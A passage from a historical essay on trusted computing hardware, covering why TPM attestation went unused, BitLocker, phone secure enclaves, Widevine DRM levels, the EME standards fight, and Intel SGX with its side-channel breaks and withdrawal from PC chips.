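The Trusted Computing Group included the scheme in version 1.2 of the TPM, and manufacturers put it in millions of chips. It addressed the privacy objection well, but few people had a reason to use it. The Windows process described earlier, which depends on a Microsoft service, is much closer to the original solution than to this scheme.

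### Why attestation went unused

Turning on a TPM was a nuisance. Microsoft's *Tip*, written for Windows 7, warned that most computers with a TPM shipped with it turned off. The owner had to enable it in the firmware settings, then initialise it and set an owner password. The rules also required someone to be physically present, so a company with ten thousand laptops would have to send staff to many desks.

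In *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*, a white paper from about 2011 that the Trusted Computing Group hosts, the NSA argued that the opt-in policy had "inadvertently hindered" companies from using more than 400 million TPMs. Several big manufacturers shipped the chips turned off, and others shipped them in different states, sometimes within a single product line. Developers therefore couldn't count on finding a working TPM and had little reason to write software for one. The agency endorsed a new interface that would let manufacturers ship TPMs ready for use.

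This suggests that the critics slowed adoption by winning a concession that left the chips off. But that can't be the whole explanation, because demand was weak before the opt-in policy existed. While critics were warning that everyone would soon demand attestation, Safford mentions that IBM had never recorded the public halves of its chips' built-in keys, because no customer had asked it to. Without that record, nobody could certify to a stranger that an IBM chip was genuine.

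Relying parties also had no correct values to compare the measurements with, because software companies didn't publish them for each version of each component and no one else built a system to collect them. *Unmitigated Risk* gives this as the main practical reason why TPMs never had the broad effect on security that their designers expected. If a company allows ten versions of its firmware, five boot loaders and twenty versions of the operating system, a register that records all three can have a thousand legitimate values. Checking each logged measurement separately reduces this to 35 values, but every patch adds another.

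A bank that demanded attestations in 2007 would have turned away nearly all its customers, and those customers had no reason to enable a chip that no bank asked about. The PC already had hundreds of millions of users, unlike the DVD at its launch.

Companies could have required attestation from their employees' laptops, which they controlled, but few did. Steven Sprague, whose firm Wave Systems sold software for managing TPMs, said in Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'* that nine times out of ten, customers didn't know they owned any. He said no manual explained how to use a TPM to log in to a Cisco or Juniper network switch, so Wave had to write its own instructions. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought the deeper problem was that employees were increasingly choosing their own devices,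 so a system for locking down company PCs was designed for a way of working that was disappearing.

Wilson reports that nobody stood when a speaker at the NSA's trusted computing conference in September 2011 asked people to stand if they thought the technology was ready to deploy.

### Nobody measured how many were on

The usual figure, that companies used only 1 or 2 per cent of TPMs, comes from Sprague, who told *Dark Reading* it was the industry consensus. His firm stood to gain from persuading companies that they were neglecting their chips, and according to the same article, there was no real way to count active TPMs.

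Other sources agree that use was low, but not on a number. Help Net Security's *Changing the status quo for security* cites research by the analyst firm Aberdeen, which found that only "a small fraction" of users had activated the chips in more than 300 million computers. In about 2012, SC Media reported that analysts found adoption slow and hard to measure. SC Media's *Crypto chip* gives more precise figures from a March 2008 Aberdeen survey. Among organisations already using TPMs, four in five used them for logging in and securing start-up, and two-thirds used them for disk encryption. Because the percentages cover only those organisations, they can't show how common TPM use was.

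Nobody seems to have measured the TPM activation rate for PCs in general during these years. A rate in the low single digits of percent is plausible for the late 2000s, before disk encryption became common. The share of TPMs that ever sent an attestation to a relying party must have been lower, since an active chip might only store its owner's keys.

So few people depended on TPMs that breaking one had little effect. In 2010 the researcher Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had hacked an Infineon TPM. *Dark Reading* mentions the hack as one more doubt about the technology, well after the complaints about cost and inflexibility.

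### BitLocker finds a use for the chip

In 2007, Microsoft gave companies a practical reason to turn on their TPMs by including BitLocker disk encryption in the Enterprise and Ultimate editions of Windows Vista. Companies and government agencies kept losing laptops that held personal data, and encryption prevented thieves from reading it.

BitLocker seals the disk's encryption key to the values in the TPM's start-up registers. If the computer starts normally, the TPM releases the key and the owner may not notice anything. If a thief moves the disk to another computer, that computer's TPM can't unseal the key. If malware has changed the boot loader, the registers hold the wrong values and the key stays locked. The owner can then use a recovery password (Krstić 2007, *New DoD encryption mandate*, cryptography mailing list).

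BitLocker avoided most of the problems that held back attestation. It compares the computer with its own earlier state, so it doesn't need a public list of good measurements. It also doesn't need anyone to certify that the chip is genuine, and it's useful even if only one person turns it on. Firmware updates remain a problem because they change the measurements, but an administrator can suspend the protection, install the update and seal the key again. The owner also holds the recovery password, so BitLocker would still work with Schoen's Owner Override.

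The TPM's makers quickly claimed success. Trusted Computing Group's *Replacing Vulnerable Software with Secure Hardware* estimates that manufacturers had shipped more than 70 million PCs with TPMs before Windows used the chips for BitLocker, and that the total would pass 200 million in 2008. These shipment figures don't show how many people used BitLocker, which the cheaper Vista editions didn't include. BitLocker also works without a TPM, so even a count of encrypted disks wouldn't show how many TPMs were in use.

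### The Pentagon buys the hardware first

The US Army decided in 2006 to require TPMs in all its new computers. It had bought Dell and Gateway laptops with the chip that March, but its technology chief told Nextgov that "we haven't fully integrated TPM with software yet" (*Army requires security hardware for all PCs*, 2006).

The rest of the military followed. The Department of Defense memo *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (3 July 2007) required staff to encrypt all sensitive data on portable devices. It also required every new server, desktop, laptop and handheld computer to include a TPM where one was available. Anyone who bought a computer without one had to justify it in writing.

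At first, the memo's encryption requirement had little to do with its TPM requirement. The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) explains that the TPM rule was included because future software would use the chip. BitLocker already used it but hadn't yet passed the government's tests for encryption products, so staff weren't allowed to use it for this data and had to buy another product. The TPM rule may not have added many chips either, since the same document notes that most new computers already came with one.

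Still, the department had reason to require the hardware early. It wasn't going to fit chips to old machines, so computers bought without them would have lacked them until they were replaced. The risk was that the software would never arrive. By 2011 the NSA had spent six years on a programme to build highly secure workstations around trusted computing. Neil Kittleson, who managed the agency's work in this area, told Wilson's audience that it "hasn't gotten the traction it needed". The department kept its requirement anyway, and NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) still recommended the chips for "current and future" uses.

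### China builds its own

A government worried about foreign control has particular reason to distrust a foreign root of trust, because nothing else in the system can check it. Anderson joked at a conference in Berlin that a future American president might have one button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off every PC there.

China has required official certification of encryption products since 1999, and in practice only Chinese-owned companies could get it, according to the Brussels think tank ECIPE. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that China set up its own group to develop trusted computing in 2006, citing security concerns, and issued a standard for a national alternative to the TPM, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), in December 2007.

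The TCM uses Chinese encryption algorithms, which a standard TPM of the time couldn't run because version 1.2 supported only RSA encryption and the SHA-1 hash. *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a set of conference slides, lists TPM chips among the products that needed a certificate before anyone could sell or use them in China. Software and firmware were exempt, which seems to have left room for TPMs that weren't separate chips.

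For manufacturers, this meant making different versions of the same computer. Lenovo's server manual *TCM/TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* states that the built-in TPM isn't supported in mainland China, but that customers there can plug in an adapter carrying either a TCM or a TPM. So, at least for this product, the preference for a national module wasn't a complete ban on the international one. TPM 2.0 later allowed a wider choice of algorithms, which Microsoft says could mean fewer special configurations for particular countries. Chinese officials were still discussing whether to make the TCM compulsory in the 2020s, and by then Microsoft required a TPM for Windows 11.

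## 2007–2019: Phones and streaming services make protected hardware ordinary

While companies left the TPMs in their PCs switched off, phone owners began using similar hardware dozens of times a day. The iPhone and Netflix's streaming service both started in 2007. Over the next decade, secure enclaves became normal in new phones, and streaming services began checking for them before sending films in high definition. Critics of trusted computing had warned about very similar checks, but few phone owners objected.

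### The iPhone 5s

When Apple launched the iPhone 5s in September 2013, its marketing chief, Phil Schiller, said that about half of smartphone customers didn't set a passcode because some found it too cumbersome, according to a quotation posted by Fordham University (2013). iPhones already had encryption hardware, but it did little for an owner with no passcode, since a thief could simply open the phone. Apple added a fingerprint reader, Touch ID, and a secure enclave to go with it. Apple's *iOS Security* (2014) and a talk by its head of security engineering, Krstić (2016), in *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security*, explain how the enclave works:

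1. The Secure Enclave is a small processor on the same chip as the main one. It has encrypted memory and runs its own software, which Apple signs. The main processor can only exchange messages with it, so malware that takes over the phone's operating system still can't read what is inside.
2. Each enclave has its own random device key, fused into the chip at the factory. Software can ask the hardware to encrypt something with this key but can't read it.
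3. When the owner types a passcode, the enclave combines it with the device key to produce a master key, which unlocks the keys to the owner's files. A thief who copies the phone's storage can't guess passcodes on a faster computer, because the device key exists only in the phone.
4. The enclave limits how quickly, and how many times, anyone can guess.
5. If the owner has turned on Touch ID, the enclave encrypts the master key with a random secret and gives that secret to the part of the enclave that handles fingerprints. The sensor encrypts each scan, so the main processor passes on data it can't read. If the print matches, the fingerprint part hands back the secret and the phone unlocks.

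In step 3 the enclave repeats a calculation many times to slow down guessing. Each round encrypts the previous result with the device key *U*, then scrambles it with a function H, so *Kᵢ* = H(Enc(*U*, *Kᵢ₋₁*)). The starting value, *K₀*, comes from the passcode. Apple set the number of rounds so that one guess took about 80 milliseconds. At that speed, trying every six-character code made of lowercase letters and digits would take more than five and a half years.

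But most people used four-digit passcodes. There are only 10,000 of these, so trying them all at 80 milliseconds each takes about 13 minutes. The enclave also enforced a five-second delay after a wrong guess, which raises the total to roughly 14 hours. That still wouldn't stop a patient thief, so limiting the number of guesses matters much more than slowing them down. In 2014, erasing the phone after ten wrong passcodes was an optional setting. By 2016, according to Krstić, the enclave itself stopped processing attempts after ten. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* says that in devices released since autumn 2020, a separate storage chip counts the attempts and erases the protected data once the limit is reached.

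The owner still has to trust Apple about the device key. Apple has said from the start that it keeps no copy. Since the A9 chip of 2015, the enclave has generated its own key during manufacturing, so the key is never visible outside the chip.

Unlocking a phone this way doesn't involve a remote relying party. Like BitLocker, the enclave would still work with Schoen's Owner Override, since it is meant to shut out thieves, not the owner. Apple opened Touch ID to other companies' apps in 2014, as Benson and Sykora (2014) told developers in *Keychain and Authentication with Touch ID*. An app received only the result of the check, not the fingerprint.

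The complaints that arose were about fingerprints rather than control. MacRumors' *Touch ID and A7 Secure Enclave Detailed in Updated Apple Security Document* (2014) reports that users and government officials raised privacy concerns after the launch. Apple replied that it stored only data derived from a print, not an image, and published details of the enclave.

By April 2016 Apple was telling analysts that the average iPhone user unlocked the phone 80 times a day. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Average iPhone User Unlocks Their Device 80 Times A Day* (2016) also reports that 89 per cent of people whose phones had Touch ID used it, though in other coverage of the same briefing that figure includes people who used only a passcode. Either way, far more people were locking their phones than Schiller's "about half".

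People adopted the enclave because it saved them typing, but they didn't choose better passcodes. Apple had argued that a long passcode was practical for people who rarely had to type it. LERSSE's *Touch ID*, a summary of three user studies by a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, reports that Touch ID owners still used weak codes and that more than 30 per cent of participants didn't know they could use anything other than four digits.

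### A computer that obeys its maker

The iPhone also gives Apple the kind of control that Anderson and Stallman had feared on the PC. It runs only an operating system that Apple has signed. Before installing one, the phone sends measurements of the new software, a nonce and its own identifier to Apple's server. The server signs the request only if Apple currently permits that version. An owner therefore can't go back to an older version that Apple no longer permits, and during this period she could generally install only apps that Apple had approved.

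Some owners objected and "jailbroke" their phones to run other software, which US copyright officials made legal in 2010 by granting an exemption. But only a minority of owners did this. PC owners in 2003 were defending things they already did, such as replacing Windows or running Samba. The iPhone had been closed since its first day on sale, so its buyers weren't losing anything they had been able to do on it. The restrictions also came with a product they wanted, whereas the TPM had arrived with a list of possible future uses.

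### Android closes the gap

Apple could introduce all the parts at once because it designed the chip, the operating system and the phone, whereas no single company designed all three for Android.

Most Android phones use processor designs from the British company ARM. These include TrustZone, which divides a processor into an ordinary mode, where Android runs, and a secure mode with its own small operating system. Hardware stops software in the ordinary mode from reading the secure mode's memory. The two modes usually share the same processor cores, whereas Apple's enclave has its own. Android Authority notes that every processor in ARM's Cortex-A family, the kind found in phones, has TrustZone.

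That made the hardware common long before apps could count on it. A chip maker such as Qualcomm had to supply software for the secure side, the phone maker had to install secret keys in its factory, and Google had to give app developers one way to use all the different versions. If any of them did nothing, TrustZone was useless to apps. PC makers and software companies had been stuck in much the same way with the TPM.

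Google could break the deadlock because phone makers wanted its app store. Android itself is free, but phones sold with Google's apps have to pass Google's compatibility tests. Google raised the minimum hardware requirements behind those tests in stages. From Android 6, in 2015, a phone that offered fingerprint checks to other apps had to do the matching in a secure enclave or on a chip with a protected connection to one. *WideLeak*, a study of streaming apps by Patat, Sabt and Fouque, dates the general requirement for an enclave to Android 7, released in 2016. Older models were largely exempt, so the requirement spread as people replaced their phones.

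Android 7 also introduced key attestation, which lets an app's server check that a key is inside an enclave. The server sends a random number. The phone's enclave creates a new key and signs a certificate containing that number, the limits on how the key may be used, and whether the phone started with approved software. The server checks that the signature traces back to Google. New phones with Google's apps had to support this from Android 8, in 2017. Google told manufacturers to put each signing key on at least 100,000 phones so that apps couldn't use it to track people. If somebody extracts one of these signing keys, revoking it affects every phone that shares it.

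The rules got attestation into phones, but they couldn't make developers check it properly. Google also offered SafetyNet, a service that reported whether a phone seemed to have been tampered with. *WideLeak* cites research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which more than half of the apps examined made checks that were trivial to bypass, and none used SafetyNet correctly. Bove's survey found that few developers called enclave features directly, though the streaming companies did.

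### How a streaming service chooses the picture

Film studios had relied on licence contracts to control disc players, and they expected similar protection from streaming services. On Android, the services mostly use Widevine, a DRM system Google bought in 2010. Apple has FairPlay and Microsoft has PlayReady, so a service usually has to support several systems.

*A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems for Secure Mobile Content* (Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, 2023) describes Widevine's three security levels. At L1, the top level, the phone decrypts and processes video inside its enclave. At L2, only the decryption happens there. L3 relies on software that Google has scrambled to make it hard to analyse. Android phones use L1 or L3, and those with L3 normally get video below high definition.

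Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022), in *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*, worked out the exchange by taking the undocumented software apart. Together with Google's *Overview* of the system, their account gives these steps:

1. The phone maker installs a secret key in each phone. This is the root of trust.
2. When the phone first needs it, Widevine uses that key to obtain a second one from a provisioning server.
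3. The streaming app asks for a film. The phone signs a licence request with the second key and includes a nonce and details such as its model and Widevine version.
4. The streaming company's own server checks the request, adds its business rules, and passes it to a Widevine licence server.
5. The licence server returns the film's decryption keys in encrypted form. On an L1 phone, only the enclave can open them.

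The service encrypts each resolution with a different key, so it can give an L3 phone the key to the standard-definition version and hold back the others. *WideLeak* found that all ten Android apps it tested used separate keys for different resolutions. Checks were looser on PCs, where one project got 1080p video from Netflix with software-only protection.

Netflix's hardware requirement for high-definition video was attestation at the enforced stage, but with a mild penalty. Netflix could impose it when almost no Android phone qualified because everyone else could still watch at lower quality, whereas a bank that required TPMs in 2007 would have shut out customers who lacked them. Digital Trends reported in about 2015 that Netflix's high-definition list included only seven Android tablets and a few phones. Most phones got 480p, roughly the quality of a DVD.

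### Why phone makers paid for the top level

Google charges nothing for the licence service, and according to its *Widevine* page, it also gives device and chip makers free integration tools. But chip makers still have to write the L1 software for their own enclaves, and phone makers have to install the keys and maintain the result. Gadget Hacks' *Netflix Caps Video Quality Based on Your Phone's Widevine DRM Level* reports that Netflix also approved phone models one by one, so a phone with L1 could still be limited to lower-quality video.

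Neither the studios nor the streaming services paid phone makers for this. They didn't need to, because a customer with a blurred picture on an expensive new phone would blame the phone. XDA Developers' *Some Flagship Android Phones Don’t Support Netflix/Amazon Prime Video in HD* described top-of-the-range models that lacked L1. OnePlus sold two such phones in 2017. The following year it offered an upgrade, but owners had to post their phones to the company to get it, which cost much more than doing the work in the factory would have.

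Phone owners faced a different drawback. ASUS tells customers that unlocking a phone, usually the first step towards replacing its software, limits it to Widevine L3. The limit is the same whether the owner wants to pirate films or install a more secure version of Android. Schoen had made this complaint in 2003. This time the problem affected few people, and they could still watch films, though with a less sharp picture.

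### DRM comes to the web browser

Browsers had no built-in DRM, so early streaming sites relied on plug-ins such as Microsoft's Silverlight. In 2012, as browser makers began to phase out plug-ins, Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed a replacement, Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. EME gives web pages a common interface to whatever DRM module a browser contains. The page gets a licence request from the module, forwards it to the licence server, and passes the response back. EME doesn't specify the module, which can remain secret, and it doesn't require protected hardware.

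Supporters, including the W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, argued that studios would insist on DRM whatever the W3C did. They said that without a standard, services would push people from the browser to their own apps, which could collect more data. A browser could at least confine the DRM module and limit the information it could collect about the user.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation led the opposition to EME. It objected that the standard would give companies new legal power as well as a technical tool, because US law restricted breaking DRM even for a lawful purpose. A security researcher, or a developer adapting videos for blind viewers, could be sued. Companies making new browsers would also need permission from the owner of a DRM module to play popular films. As a compromise, the foundation proposed that W3C members promise not to sue people who bypassed the DRM for otherwise legal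 reasons. The W3C published the standard without that promise.

Berners-Lee approved the EME standard in July 2017, and the foundation appealed his decision to the W3C's members. They voted 108 to 57 in favour of the standard, with 20 abstentions. The W3C published it on 18 September, and the foundation resigned the same day.

Most browser makers had decided to support DRM by then. Mozilla disliked DRM but agreed in 2014 to support EME in Firefox, because it feared losing users who couldn't watch films. Supporters of EME were therefore probably right that the W3C couldn't have kept DRM off the web. Their argument that it would protect privacy now looks weaker, because Patat and colleagues found that Widevine sends servers information that identifies the device, which could let companies track viewers without their consent.

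The legal worry also had some basis. Patat and colleagues blame copyright law for how little anyone had published on Widevine's security. US officials widened the law's exemption for researchers in 2018, and Google later paid the team a reward for reporting flaws. But in November 2020 Google used the same law to remove every copy of a program containing an extracted Widevine key from the code-sharing site GitHub.

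### Breaks that services could live with

That program attacked L3, which researchers had broken repeatedly. David Buchanan announced in 2019 that he had broken the Chrome version. Patat and colleagues later recovered the L3 root of trust from a Nexus 5, a 2013 phone that Google no longer updated. They used it to make unprotected copies of films from six services, including Netflix, but only at resolutions up to 960 by 540 pixels. In 2021, Q. Zhao extracted the L1 key from a newer Google phone but did not show how to decrypt a film with it.

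Google can revoke phones that are no longer secure, but each streaming service decides whether to enforce the revocation. In the *WideLeak* tests, Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to serve the Nexus 5, while the other seven services still played films on it at low resolution. Patat and colleagues conclude that many services care more about reaching customers than about applying the revocation rules. Cutting off an old model loses subscribers, and a pirate who finds one other weak device can still leak the films. Some services were careless even when better security wouldn't have lost them customers. Netflix sent its soundtracks unencrypted and told the researchers it hadn't known.

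In 2016 Gal Beniamini used a flaw in Widevine's code to get inside the secure side of phones with Qualcomm chips. He then exploited a second flaw there to extract keys that protected the phones' encrypted storage. A thief who did the same could guess a passcode on fast computers instead of on the phone, which an enclave is supposed to prevent. The break mattered more to phone owners than to studios, because software that protected studios had made the owners' data less safe. Manufacturers could fix both flaws with updates, and Google made enclaves compulsory that same year, so the break did not visibly slow adoption.

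### Which causes mattered

Phones got a useful feature, default settings, a powerful gatekeeper and a penalty for non-compliance within a few years. Nobody can cleanly measure the effect of each, but a few comparisons help to separate them.

iPhones had encryption hardware before 2013, and it was always on, yet about half of smartphone owners didn't set the passcode it depended on. So having the hardware active by default wasn't enough. Many more people locked their phones once a fingerprint made it quick. Default activation still mattered, since Touch ID would have reached far fewer people if they had first had to enable the enclave in a firmware menu, as PC owners did with the TPM.

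Control by a single company seems to have affected the speed of adoption more than the final result. Apple put an enclave in its main phone in 2013, and Google required one about three years later, through contracts with dozens of manufacturers. Both succeeded because they controlled something others needed. Where Google left a feature optional, as with Protected Confirmation, developers made little use of it, even though it protected users.

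The threat of losing access explains the adoption of L1 better than that of fingerprint readers. Phone owners did not ask for a protected video path, and the only effect they could see was a picture quality that services would otherwise have withheld. The pressure worked because it fell on manufacturers, who could add the protection before a phone left the factory. On PCs, services accepted software-only protection in the most popular browsers, and those browsers kept using it.

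## 2013–2022: Intel SGX arrives on PCs and is withdrawn

Film studios were stricter about 4K discs on PCs than streaming services were about browsers. Software alone can't hide a disc key well, because anyone who controls a PC's operating system can inspect the programs running on it. Intel's Software Guard Extensions, or SGX, let a program keep code and data in memory that the operating system couldn't read.

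Intel introduced SGX in 2013, according to The Register's *Signal taps up Intel's SGX to (hopefully) stop contacts falling into hackers* (2017). Like Microsoft's abandoned Palladium, SGX protected individual programs while they ran, but it didn't need a separate security kernel beside Windows. It first shipped in 6th-generation Core processors, according to Intel's *Security Based on Hardware Strengthens Software*. Those processors went on sale in 2015, and about six years later Intel was leaving SGX out of new PC chips.

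### How a program creates an enclave

The enclaves in phones mostly run software chosen by the phone's maker. Intel designed SGX so that an ordinary application could create its own. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, describe the original version:

1. The processor reserves part of the computer's memory for enclaves and encrypts it. If any outside software tries to read it, including the operating system, the processor returns meaningless data.
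2. An application asks the operating system to set up an enclave. The processor copies the enclave's code into the reserved memory in small pages and hashes it along the way.
3. When the last page is in, the processor closes the enclave to further loading and finalises the hash, which becomes the enclave's measurement.
4. The rest of the application can now call the enclave, but only at entry points that its developer chose.

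The operating system can see everything loaded into the enclave during step 2, so developers can't hide secrets in the code. A relying party has to send the secrets after checking the measurement.

Costan and Devadas give the example of an online service that processes confidential medical images. The code that decrypts and analyses the images runs inside the enclave, while the code that receives the uploads stays outside. The measurement therefore covers one small program instead of everything the computer loaded, which removed much of the difficulty that had held back TPM attestation. As Unmitigated Risk points out, each enclave program has a single correct hash, which its developer can publish.

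### Attestation through Intel's service

Each SGX chip left the factory with two secrets. Intel kept a copy of one so that it could recognise the chip when the chip went online to get its attestation key. The chip generated the other itself and used it to encrypt the attestation key for storage.

Suppose a film company's server wants to send disc keys to an enclave on somebody's PC:

1. The server picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ*, where *g* is a public number and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The enclave picks its own secret *b* and calculates *gᵇ*. Each side can now work out the shared key *K* = *gᵃᵇ*, but an eavesdropper can't.
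2. The processor produces a report containing the enclave's measurement *M* and a message tied to this exchange. Only another enclave on the same chip, the "quoting enclave" written by Intel, can check the report.
3. The quoting enclave uses the chip's attestation key, *A*, to produce σ = Sign(*A*, *gᵃ* ‖ *gᵇ* ‖ *M*).
4. The server forwards the result to Intel's attestation service, which reports whether a genuine chip signed it and whether that chip has the fixes for all known flaws.
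5. If the server is satisfied, it encrypts the disc keys with *K* and sends them.

If *gᵇ* were not signed together with *M*, malware on the PC could pass along a real enclave's attestation, substitute its own number for *gᵇ*, and receive the disc keys.

The signatures were anonymous, so Intel could confirm that one of its chips had signed, but not which one. Brickell, who had helped design anonymous attestation for the TPM, also helped design this scheme.

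### What put developers off

At first, all the enclaves on a machine had to share only 128 MB of protected memory. An enclave also couldn't call the operating system directly to open a file or use the network, because Intel designed SGX on the assumption that the operating system could be an attacker. Developers therefore had to split each program into a trusted and an untrusted part. According to *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (2022), even researchers had resorted to converting programs by hand.

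Developers also needed Intel's approval. In the original design, the processor started a finished enclave only if a "launch enclave" written by Intel had authorised it. Intel's official documents said little about why, but Costan and Devadas found in the company's patents that the check was meant to ensure each developer had a business relationship with Intel.

Costan and Devadas argued that Intel's check couldn't benefit the computer's owner. The operating system already sees an enclave's code as it loads and can refuse to start it, so an owner who wants to restrict enclaves can do so without Intel. The check wasn't needed to stop malware either, because an enclave can't access files or the network without the operating system's help. But it could let Intel, which dominated the market for PC and server processors, decide which software companies succeeded. Costan and Devadas acknowledged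 that the patents might not reflect Intel's current plans. Apple was at least as strict about iPhone apps, but it offered developers a large app market in return. Intel wanted developers to get its permission before anyone had shown that enclaves would sell software.

SGX could also be disabled. Intel told people who wanted to play 4K discs that they needed SGX "enabled in the BIOS", the same firmware settings that had kept many TPMs idle. It's unclear how many PCs shipped with SGX off, but developers couldn't assume that a customer with the right processor had a working enclave.

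### The few programs that used it

Cloosters, Rodler and Davi (2020) looked for enclaves to test for programming errors and reported in *TeeRex* that it was "highly challenging" to find projects that used SGX at all. Their collection included sample code from Intel and the fingerprint software on some Dell and Lenovo laptops. They found exploitable flaws in every enclave they analysed except the one belonging to the encrypted messaging app Signal.

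Signal needed to tell new users which of their contacts already had the app. The app used to send Signal's server a hash of each phone number in the user's address book, but there are so few possible phone numbers that anyone with the hashes could work out the originals. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, wrote in *Technology preview* (moxie0, 2017) that most people imagined SGX running on a customer's device to protect films. Signal put the enclave on its own server instead. The user's phone requests an attestation from the enclave, checks that its measurement matches Signal's published code, and only then sends the contacts, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.

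Here the relying party is the user's phone, and the machine it checks belongs to Signal. Schoen's Owner Override would defeat the scheme, because Signal could then attest to software it wasn't running. SGX restricts the machine's owner, as it does in DRM, but Signal wanted the restriction because it allowed the company to prove that it couldn't read people's address books. Cryptography Engineering's *A few thoughts about Signal's Secure Value Recovery* (2020) describes how Signal later used SGX to protect users' account recovery data as well.

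The operating system on Signal's server couldn't read the enclave's memory, but it could see which addresses the enclave used and deduce the phone numbers from them. Signal first had the enclave read the entire list of registered users for each batch of requests, so that the access pattern was always the same. With a billion users, that means a billion reads, whereas an ordinary search for one number takes about 30 steps. In *Technology Deep Dive*, Signal engineer gconnell (2022) described a replacement that shuffles the data each time the enclave reads it. Each of the 30 steps then takes about 30 reads and 30 writes, so a search needs about 30 × (30 + 30) = 1,800 memory operations.

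The best-known use of SGX on PCs, and the one Marlinspike had in mind, was playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, which hold films in 4K. CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play them, and it required SGX. Earlier players had shipped with disc keys inside them, where hackers could find them. PowerDVD instead downloaded its keys for AACS 2, the new version of the Blu-ray protection system, only after its enclave had attested to CyberLink's server.

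### Foreshadow and its successors

An enclave shares the processor's caches and other circuits with the software around it, and most attacks on SGX exploited traces that the enclave left there. In August 2018 *Foreshadow*, by Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, showed how to read an enclave's memory and extract the chip's attestation key. An attacker with that key could forge attestations for software that wasn't running in an enclave.

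Intel's *Resources and Response to Side Channel L1 Terminal Fault* says that the company had already released new microcode, the processor's internal software, and knew of no real-world attacks. But according to the Foreshadow website, a single compromised machine could erode trust in all the others because the signatures were anonymous. The TPM's anonymous attestation had the same weakness, but few people had relied on it.

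Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK: SGX.Fail*, surveyed nearly thirty kinds of attack. These are some of the most serious:

| Attack | Made public | What it could expose | Intel's microcode fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Enclave memory, including the attestation key | Second quarter of 2018 |
| MDS | 2019 | Data moving through the processor | First to third quarter of 2019 |
| Plundervolt | 2019 | Encryption keys | Fourth quarter of 2019 |
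| CacheOut | 2020 | Enclave memory, including the attestation key | Second quarter of 2020 |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | Enclave memory, including the attestation key | Fourth quarter of 2022 |

Newer chips didn't solve the problem. The two newest chip families in the survey were immune to Foreshadow, MDS and CacheOut, but they were the only ones affected by ÆPIC Leak.

### How long repairs took

Intel's fixes reached PCs slowly. Windows could install new microcode, but only after the chip had derived its attestation keys, so Intel's service still classed the machine as out of date. To fix this, the owner needed a firmware update from the PC's manufacturer and usually had to install it by hand.

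Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every firmware update they could find from six manufacturers and checked when fixes for six SGX flaws appeared in them. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to release fixes for half of its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures probably understate the delays, because the researchers assumed that every product that could get a fix had received one by the end of the survey. They also couldn't tell how many owners installed the updates.

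During each delay, relying parties had to either turn away honest customers with unpatched PCs or accept attestations that might be forged. Van Schaik and colleagues found that CyberLink's server sent disc keys even to PCs that Intel's service had flagged as out of date. They used Foreshadow, by then an old attack, to extract an attestation key from an unpatched laptop, forged an attestation, and downloaded disc keys to a program running outside SGX. They could then play a 4K disc on a computer with no SGX support. Streaming services had also accepted insecure phones, but they limited the picture quality.

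### When Intel vouched for vulnerable chips

A stricter relying party could still use attestation to refuse machines without the fix. Once Intel had completed what it called a recovery, a chip needed the new microcode to count as trusted. But this depended on Intel updating its service promptly.

Intel learned of ÆPIC Leak through a private disclosure in December 2021, and the paper was published on 9 August 2022. Intel planned to complete the recovery by 7 March 2023. Two months after publication, its service still classed vulnerable machines as fully trusted. Intel did this to give manufacturers time to distribute updates, according to *How Stuff Gets eXposed* on the survey team's website, SGX.Fail.

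In the meantime, van Schaik and colleagues used the flaw to attack Secret Network, a blockchain worth about $150 million that promised private transactions. Each computer that joined the network had to attest, and then received a copy of a master key inside its enclave. The researchers bought a vulnerable server, joined like anyone else, and extracted the key. It could decrypt every private transaction since the network began, though it didn't let them steal funds directly.

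Secret Network stopped accepting new computers on 4 October, three days after the researchers reported the problem, and later switched to a new master key. Neither step could protect old transactions if someone else had already copied the old key. The network's developers estimated that 4 per cent of the computers registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. After the disclosure, Intel brought its recovery forward to 29 November for some chips and January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

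Signal's users were less exposed to this kind of forgery. *SGAxe* used CacheOut to extract an attestation key and examined what a forger could do to Signal with one. The forger could pass off a fake enclave as a real one, but would also have to take over or impersonate Signal's server before any phone sent its contacts. SGX was an extra layer of protection for Signal, whereas Secret Network's privacy depended almost entirely on SGX because it let strangers hold the master key on their own hardware.

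### Owners of new PCs lose 4K discs

*Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (Brinkmann, 2022) reported in January 2022 that Intel's datasheets for its 11th- and 12th-generation desktop processors list SGX as deprecated. Intel confirmed that PCs with these or newer chips couldn't play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, though 1080p Blu-rays still worked.

CyberLink decided that it was no longer feasible to support 4K discs on newer processors and the latest version of Windows. It advised customers who wanted to keep watching them to stay on a 7th- to 10th-generation Intel chip and not to move to Windows 11 or update their Intel drivers, since an update might remove support for SGX, which was used to keep the films secure.

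The loss of 4K Blu-ray playback affected few people. As What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* pointed out, not many PCs still had a disc drive, and owners could buy a separate player or a games console. But those affected had no licensed way to play 4K discs on a PC with the new chips, because this was one of the rare PC uses of SGX that had reached the enforced stage.

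### Why Intel dropped it

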